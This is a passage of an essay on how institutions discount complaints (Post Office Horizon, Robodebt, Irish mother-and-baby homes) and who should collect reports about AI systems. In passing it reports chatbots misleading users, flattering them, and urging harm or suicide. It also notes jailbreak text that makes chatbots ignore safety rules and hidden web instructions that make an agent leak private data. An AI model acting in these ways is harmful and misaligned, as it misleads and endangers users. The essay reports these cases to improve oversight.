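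In its final report, published in January 2021, the commission accepted that the mothers had had little choice, but said it had found very little evidence that anyone had forcibly taken their children. Women had told the Confidential Committee that this had happened to them. The commission didn't accuse them of lying, but it said that some witnesses had given "clearly incorrect" evidence and suggested that meetings with other residents and inaccurate news coverage had probably contaminated their accounts.

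The historian Mary Daly, one of the three commissioners, explained at an Oxford seminar that June why the commission had kept the accounts separate from the other evidence. She said they were unsworn and untested, and that combining them with the rest would have taken hundreds of hours of checking against registers and other sources. The commission also had to show its criticisms to the people and institutions concerned, who could challenge them.

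Survivors replied that nobody had made it clear to them how little their accounts to the Confidential Committee would count. Some couldn't recognise their own accounts in its report. They had trouble proving this because the commission had deleted the recordings of their interviews. Technicians later recovered the recordings from backup tapes. A group of legal scholars rewrote the commission's summary by applying human rights law to the same published material, and reached much harsher conclusions.

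Philomena Lee and Mary Harney, who had both given evidence, went to the High Court. In December 2021 the State acknowledged that the commission had broken its statutory duty by failing to show identifiable people the relevant parts of its draft. It also acknowledged that some survivors do not accept the report as a true and full account of their experiences. The admission was about procedure and didn't settle what had happened in the homes.

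The commissioners were right that an untested account shouldn't be enough to condemn a named nun. But a general finding about how adoptions worked doesn't accuse any individual, and dozens of similar accounts are evidence for it even if none was sworn. Contamination is a danger, as the survivors who remembered Mengele show. The commission could have checked for it as Browning did, though this would have caused the delay that Daly described.

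### How institutions discount reports

Handling complaints one at a time can hide a fault even when every official reasons correctly. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an accounting system is faulty, and a subpostmaster's complaint is 1.5 times as likely if it is faulty as if it isn't. An official who sees only that complaint should raise the chance of a fault to about 7%, and may sensibly close the file. If ten officials each see one such complaint, all ten may close their files. An official who saw all ten complaints, and knew they were independent, would multiply the initial odds of 1 to 19 by 1.5 ten times, giving odds of about 58 to 19, or a 75% chance of a fault.

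An adviser who tells a caller that she is the only one with a problem also makes it harder for her to trust her own judgement. If she believes that thousands of other branches balance and hers doesn't, she has good reason to suspect herself or her staff. She may then pay the shortfall and never complain again. Australian claimants who won at the tribunal didn't know about each other either, and some of the university staff in Ahmed's study had to meet human resources one at a time about a problem they shared.

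In all three cases, officials also tested complaints against the records that people were disputing, which could not show whether the complaints were true. The Post Office used Horizon's figures to prove that money was missing. Australian officials used an average to reject more precise fortnightly reports. In Ireland, a mother's signature on an adoption form is good evidence that she signed it, but the people who gave her the form also kept the registers.

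Some officials judged complainants by their motives. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, told a jury in October 2010 that Horizon might be at fault for a shortfall of about £74,000. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Afterwards, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would deter others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". In Australia, the Royal Commission found that the minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using benefit recipients' information in the media to distract from and discourage criticism of Robodebt.

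Motive matters to some extent. Anyone accused of theft, guilty or innocent, has a motive to blame the computer, so that defence alone is almost no evidence either way. But many subpostmasters had rung the helpline about unexplained losses before anyone accused them. A thief would have had less reason to draw attention to the missing money, so those calls were much better evidence. The Post Office also had a motive to deny faults, but nobody there seems to have discounted its denials because of it.

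That motive grew with every prosecution, because admitting a fault would put earlier convictions in doubt. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, warned in an internal report that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that it would have to halt all its prosecutions if it seemed to doubt its own system. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches and that Misra's jury never heard about. In their notes, the staff warned that publicity could affect court cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon".

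By 2013 the Post Office had finally started a weekly call to bring together reports of Horizon problems. A barrister, Simon Clarke, then learned of an instruction to shred the minutes and advised the Post Office in writing that it must keep them. In Australia, officials avoided unwelcome legal advice by leaving it in draft. A law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion in 2018 that debts based only on averaging were unlawful, and the department never had it finalised.

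### Prejudice or incentives

The standard philosophical account of why people aren't believed is Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credit. Her main example is from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. A juror who has good reason to think a truthful witness is a liar makes an honest mistake, which Fricker doesn't count as testimonial injustice.

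The account explains part of the Horizon case. Post Office investigators used a form that sorted suspects by offensive racial labels, and some subpostmasters of South Asian origin say staff treated them as likely thieves. Finding out how much prejudice affected decisions would require comparing how the Post Office treated subpostmasters of different backgrounds with similar branch shortfalls.

But prejudice can't be the main explanation, because the Post Office also rejected reports from people who would normally be believed. These included white subpostmasters who were well respected in their villages, and the accountants at Second Sight, whom the Post Office had chosen itself. The Australian department likewise disregarded a law professor and lawyers on its own side. All of these people brought unwelcome news. If the Post Office had trained its staff to overcome their prejudices but changed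 nothing else, its managers would still have had hundreds of convictions to defend.

In Robodebt, prejudice probably affected the design more than the handling of individual complaints. Tudge warned on television in December 2016 that the government would track down people with welfare debts and that they might go to prison. A government that expected claimants to cheat would find it natural to make them prove their innocence, and also convenient, because the 2015 budget counted on savings of more than A$1 billion.

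The Irish case fits a broader version of Fricker's idea. Elizabeth Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, argues that people can suffer testimonial injustice even when no hearer is prejudiced, if an institution relies on marks of credibility that some groups have had less chance to acquire. The commission treated an oath as such a mark. It sent most survivors to a committee that took no oaths, then gave their accounts less weight because they were unsworn. The commissioners may have had no prejudice against these women. Better rules would have helped the survivors more than better-disposed commissioners would have.

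### Why automatic belief also fails

Some complaints are false, and believing them can ruin people. In 2014 Carl Beech told London's Metropolitan Police that a group of prominent men had abused him and murdered three boys. That year, national police inspectors recommended that officers always presume a victim is telling the truth. A senior detective said on television that Beech's account was "credible and true" before his team had tested it. Police investigated for about 16 months and searched the homes of elderly men, but brought no charges against them. In 2019 a jury convicted Beech of perverting the course of justice and fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

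Sir Richard Henriques, a retired judge who reviewed the investigation, objected to the instruction to believe because he thought it reversed the burden of proof. He recommended that police call people "complainants" until a court had decided the case. His argument resembles the subpostmasters' complaint about the presumption that computers work, because in both cases the investigator starts with a conclusion and the accused has to disprove it.

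Not every convicted subpostmaster was innocent. Of the 42 people whose appeals the Court of Appeal decided in April 2021, three lost because the judges found that the cases against them had not depended on Horizon's figures. Parliament later quashed convictions as a group, which probably cleared some guilty people too. That was defensible after so many years of delay, but it would not have been necessary if someone had sorted the cases properly when the evidence was fresh.

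### A procedure that is fair to both sides

An institution can take a complaint seriously without deciding that it is true. The first step is to record it in the complainant's own words and give her a copy, so that she can later show what she said and when. Someone with no stake in the outcome should then read all the complaints together and tell each complainant how many others have described the same thing.

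Whoever holds the records should have to produce the evidence. If a subpostmaster gives a date and an amount and says the figure is wrong, the Post Office should have to hand over the relevant error logs. A claimant who disputes an income average should be able to ask the department to get the payslips. Until the evidence is produced, the institution shouldn't collect the money or prosecute. Some dishonest people would gain a few months' delay, but that is acceptable because an office can still recover a $5,200 debt after three months, while a prison sentence can't be undone.

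Investigators should also separate what went wrong from who is to blame. An auditor can combine many modest pieces of evidence to find that a benefits office paid 300 claimants late, without accusing any clerk. To name a clerk, she needs stronger evidence about that person, and she must first let the clerk see the allegation and answer it. She should show complainants who can be recognised in her report how she has used their words, which the Irish commission failed to do.

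This takes time. Williams must warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies, and by July 2026 he had sent warning letters for only two of his five remaining volumes. Meanwhile, an inquiry can publish what doesn't depend on anyone's guilt, as Williams did with his volume on redress. An institution shouldn't wait for the last volume before stopping the harm.

A department also shouldn't be able to avoid dealing with a pattern of complaints by settling individual cases. If a tribunal rules against it twice on the same ground, it should have to appeal publicly or suspend the practice for everyone. An outside body would need the power to enforce this and to see the department's legal advice, including drafts, because the officials who decide whether to seek advice are the ones with the most to lose from a bad answer.

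Finally, the institution should search its own files for other people it has wronged, because people it has already disbelieved may not write to it again, even to clear their names. The Ministry of Justice has written to ask former subpostmasters about their convictions, and 174 haven't replied. According to The Justice Gap, a lawyer for claimants told MPs that many can't face the letters because their convictions left them traumatised, afraid and mistrustful.

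## Who should collect reports about AI systems?

The Post Office received the complaints about Horizon and had the most to lose if they were true. An AI company that collects complaints about its own model is in a similar position. It has the conversations, the model and the engineers, so it can reproduce a fault and fix it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after users complained in public. It can also ignore a complaint without anyone outside knowing. A regulator or charity has no product to defend, but it usually can't see the conversation a complaint is about, and it can't change the model.

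### Developers, customers and outsiders

In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed "aggregated individual reporting", a method for collecting public reports, and they revised the proposal in 2026. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. A collector combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and must act if the results meet certain conditions.

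The developer could collect reports, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. A developer knows when it released each update, can quickly gather more data and can restore an earlier version. But it may define the problem too narrowly or keep the findings to itself. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital that buys software for its doctors, could also collect reports. The hospital can't rewrite the software, but it can change how staff use it and press the supplier for a fix. A government agency or charity that collects reports knows little beyond what people tell it, but it can put pressure on a company through the press or the courts.

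Outsiders have sometimes achieved a lot with little access. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect volunteers' reports of YouTube videos they regretted seeing. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube commented publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything in response. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, had a clearer effect. Dai and colleagues credit it with helping drivers organise and directly influencing legislation. But many outside projects depend on grants, and some disappear. UberCheats, a browser extension that had won praise, no longer exists.

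An outside body can also miss patterns if it treats every complaint separately. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the banks concerned, which must respond. This may get a customer her money back, but academic researchers have found troubling patterns by reading the bureau's complaints together.

### What a hospital system learned from its doctors

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied what doctors in a large American hospital system said about one such product. They could comment on each draft inside the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467, or 0.93%. All the comments came from 55 doctors, one of whom wrote 151.

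The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to sort the rest by topic. Of the remaining 390 comments, 72 were about medicines, including wrong names, wrong doses and missing instructions for reducing a dose gradually. Doctors also reported that the scribe had invented diagnoses and confused patients with the relatives who came with them. Another 67 comments were about sleep medicine, but these seem to reflect one specialist who commented often, so they don't show that the scribe was worse at sleep medicine than in other specialties.

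A separate pilot suggests that the comments missed many serious errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors rated 356 AI-drafted notes and found that 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, the hospital system's 50,123 appointments would have produced about 2,700 such notes, but it received only 390 comments about safety, many of them about lesser problems. The two groups of doctors may have used different products and judged errors differently, so these figures don't give a reliable reporting rate. But the large gap is consistent with the researchers' suspicion that doctors often correct mistakes without reporting them.

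The comments were still useful, because a hospital that learns of wrong doses can send the examples to the supplier and tell its doctors to check every dose. But only doctors could comment, even though a patient who reads the summary of her visit may be the first to notice that it lists her mother's illness as her own.

### Telling everyone a flaw affects

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address a different problem in *FLARE-AI*: people who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or similar matters, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Suppose a researcher discovers text that makes chatbots from four companies ignore their safety rules. To report it to all four, she has to find and fill in four forms. If she tells only one company, the other three may never hear of it, since there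 is little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting channels, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three channels allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

A single form for reporting AI flaws, developed in consultation with 49 experts, including staff of the main AI companies, has six required fields. The researcher reports whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and the answers determine the later questions. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. The researcher can then send the same report to any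 number of developers, agencies and databases.

The form keeps no copy of the reports, which leaves reporters in control and avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. But nobody will notice that 500 people have described the same problem unless a recipient combines their reports. Dai and colleagues similarly say that flaw disclosure in general covers the reporting part of their method but leaves out combining the reports and acting on the result.

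Flaw disclosure works best when one person can demonstrate the fault, as with the text that defeats four chatbots. It works poorly when a lender's program refuses too many applicants from one group, because no single applicant can demonstrate that. Aggregated reporting is designed for cases like the lender's, but would be slow for a flaw that an engineer could confirm in a minute. The same report could serve both purposes if one recipient fixed the fault and another counted the reports. Security researchers have tried early versions of the form on real flaws, but Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

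### What buttons and news stories miss

The simplest channel is the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. People can click it while they are still annoyed, and the company knows which answer they disliked. But only the company receives the click, and users can't use it to describe something that happened a week later. Training on clicks can also make a model worse, as it did with GPT-4o.

Outside the companies, the best-known collections are incident databases, which draw largely on the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches news reports from around the world. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public, and its numbering had reached at least 1,075 when Dai and colleagues described it. Incident 1,075 was the use of banned facial recognition software by police in New Orleans. The harm was the use itself, so the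 entry doesn't record how often the software picked out the wrong person. Journalists also favour deaths, famous companies and absurd mistakes, and are unlikely to write about a program that underpays one family's benefit by £12 a week.

The databases define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. A self-driving car that narrowly missed a cyclist could therefore appear in the AI Incident Database but not in the OECD's.

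Public information also rarely explains why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sends someone's private data to a stranger. A web page may have contained hidden instructions, the developer may have failed to screen what the agent read, or the agent may have had access to accounts it didn't need. An investigator would need the agent's activity logs, technical documents about the system and details of the tools it used to determine the cause. The paper recommends that developers keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

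Developers can't rely on their own automatic alarms either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in cloud services that run generative AI, which found that people reported 38.3% of the faults before automated monitors did, or when the monitors never did. Some of those people may have been the companies' own engineers, so customers may have reported a smaller share.

### Letting AI read the conversations

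A developer can also search conversations for problems that nobody reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with its own models. OpenAI searches past ChatGPT conversations, from people whose settings allow it, for ones in which the user became more upset or discouraged. It then judges whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and groups similar problems.

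Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, but if 2% of other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of those with a worsening mood would, and the remaining 96% would be false leads. The method therefore depends heavily on the second step, in which a model judges what went wrong. In OpenAI's tests, newer models agreed more closely with human experts about how serious a problem was.

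The method finds everyday problems that few people would bother to report. One user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT named a different earthquake and kept insisting on it. Another waited hours because ChatGPT had promised to do work in the background, which it could not do.

The main objection is that a log stops when the user stops typing. One user asked ChatGPT for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and the program deleted entire rows. OpenAI's models could detect the mistake only because the user returned to say that all the data had gone. If the user had closed the window instead, the conversation would have looked like a success. A log would also show nothing unusual if someone took a wrong dose on ChatGPT's advice and ended up in hospital.

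Logs also leave out people who never took part in the conversation. One user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly aggressive ways to do it. Another asked it to improve a message begging someone for a gift card, which may have been a scam. The models flagged these conversations because the users sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls the second "a fortunate catch". They might have missed a scammer who sounded cheerful. They might also miss a chatbot that flatters people, since people who enjoy flattery have no reason to sound upset.

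Outsiders can't easily check what happens in a chat. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that only the user and the company can see it, so an independent audit may depend on users donating their conversations. Belli, who co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the effects of its algorithms, warns against relying on companies to grant access voluntarily. Twitter gave academics free access to its data until 2023, then began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month.

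A collector could avoid part of the problem by asking each person who files a report for permission to see the conversation, and then requiring the company to produce it. The collector would then have both the log and the person's account of what happened afterwards.

### People who never used the system

A welfare applicant whose claim is processed by a program has no conversation with it to donate. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how such a person might get a mistake corrected in one Dutch city. The city's program, Avola, applies the written welfare rules to an applicant's details and makes a recommendation to a caseworker, who has the final say. The city describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms. The researchers asked eight people from the city government, the ombudsman's office and campaign groups about the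 register, and had most of them map who controls the program and who can correct it.

Staff send a complaint about a decision to the relevant department, which gives it to the applicant's caseworker. The caseworker may well correct that decision. But if nobody compares the complaints, the city may not notice that Avola keeps making the same error, and so won't ask the developer to fix it. De Troya and colleagues raise this as a possibility but did not observe it. They did find that the city kept no figures on Avola's errors. In its own assessment of the program, the city described the errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached", though it can't know that they are marginal without counting them.

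The register was supposed to help people hold the city to account. It showed that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but did not include the results. One member of the ombudsman's staff thought it gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Participants named other places where an applicant could complain, including the ombudsman, the data protection authority and a civil court. Complaints about the same error could therefore go to different bodies that never compare them.

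An ombudsman is better placed than the developer to collect reports about systems like this. Dutch municipal ombudsmen can investigate a city independently, and the city has to cooperate. They already hear from people who would never look up an algorithm in a register. The study involved one program, one city and no welfare applicants, so it can't show how often complaints get lost this way. Any city could find out by reading a year's complaints together.

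### A regulator with one employee

An independent collector does little good if it can't review the reports it receives. South Korea's communications standards regulator received 119 complaints about AI chatbot sites over more than three years and has not finished reviewing 76 of them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Of those, 43 have been pending for more than 180 days, including one for 494. Most of the 119 were about content harmful to minors, and the regulator has a single employee to handle such complaints. It has no guidelines for chatbots, so that employee has to decide each case alone, and staff change posts every two years.

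Meanwhile, the services have kept growing. Zeta, an app on which people act out stories with AI characters, grew from 950,000 to 1.54 million monthly users in a year, and more than half are teenagers. In one exchange the newspaper describes, a Zeta character urged a user to commit suicide even though the app's safety mode for minors was on.

The regulator needs both more staff to read the complaints and a law that fits chatbots. Korean law lets officials restrict designated "harmful media products" for minors, but a chatbot writes each reply for one person, so there is no fixed product to designate.

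*How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that US state attorneys general collect the reports, since they already enforce consumer protection law and could act on what they learn. All fifty states would share one hotline, which would invite good and neutral reports as well as bad ones to give a more balanced picture. That would help a little, but someone whose chatbot worked normally has no particular reason to call a hotline.

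### What the law requires

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out the choices behind any official reporting system: which events count, what information a report must contain, who must or may report, and who receives it. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have made these choices differently.

| Law and subject | Who reports | To whom | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Providers and deployers must | National authorities | With the high-risk rules, in 2027 or 2028 |
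| EU: serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers must | The EU's AI Office | Already applies |
| EU: suspected breaches of the AI Act | Anyone may | National authorities | Already applies |
| California: critical safety incidents | Developers must, the public may | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York: critical safety incidents | Developers must | The state | January 2027 |

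The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that involves a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers are the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers are the organisations that use them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that both have reporting duties for high-risk systems, but only providers do for general-purpose models. The usual reporting deadline for high-risk systems is 15 days, but it falls to ten days after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

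These deadlines for reporting incidents will have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

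Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but it doesn't have to give the complainant a decision. Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk system to make a decision with a serious effect on her. Organisations will also have to tell people when they use such a system to help decide something about them, so a job applicant could learn that a program had ranked her. The Dutch welfare applicants may get neither notice nor an explanation when Avola is used, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people.

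From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a system not made for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The amending law explains that those safeguards include correcting misuse that people have reported, so a provider that ignored such reports would have a weak defence.

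California's law, SB 53, requires a reporting channel open to both developers and the public (LegiScan's *CA SB53*). A report must give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model (CounselStack). Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Few members of the public will have a critical safety incident to report. The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An employee might witness such deception. A parent whose son stopped taking his medication on a chatbot's advice would struggle to report it under any of these four categories.

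The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers, but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. The reports are exempt from public records requests. They can go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and starting in 2027 the office will produce its own report on the incidents (CalMatters, 2025). So someone who reports an incident may never find out whether anyone read their report.

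New York's RAISE Act originally covered incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The final version uses California's definition instead (Sidhu et al.). That definition lets officials hear about some dangers before a disaster, but it still excludes ordinary complaints about chatbots.

### How to find out which arrangement works better

Dai and colleagues know of no public system of the kind they propose in mainstream use for AI, so arguments about who should run one still rest mostly on predictions. Hospitals with AI scribes would be a good place to test these predictions. A group of hospitals could randomly assign some clinics to send doctors' comments only to the supplier, and others to send them to an outside safety body as well. Some clinics under each arrangement could also invite comments from patients.

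The researchers would need a list of real faults compiled without relying on anybody's comments. With patients' consent, reviewers could check randomly chosen notes against recordings of the appointments. If a fault affected 1% of notes, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one example. The researchers could then see which of these faults each collector learned about, how soon, and how much time it spent on false leads.

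This wouldn't show who gets faults fixed fastest, because the supplier would normally fix the software for every clinic at once. To test that, the researchers could report a random half of the confirmed, low-danger faults privately to the supplier, and the other half to the supplier and a regulator at the same time. Dangerous faults would have to go to everyone immediately.

If the supplier fixed both halves equally fast, the regulator would add little for faults of that kind. The most informative cases would be faults that are expensive to fix, or that users enjoy, such as flattery in a chatbot. If developers leave those faults alone until an outsider is watching, the reports shouldn't go only to them.
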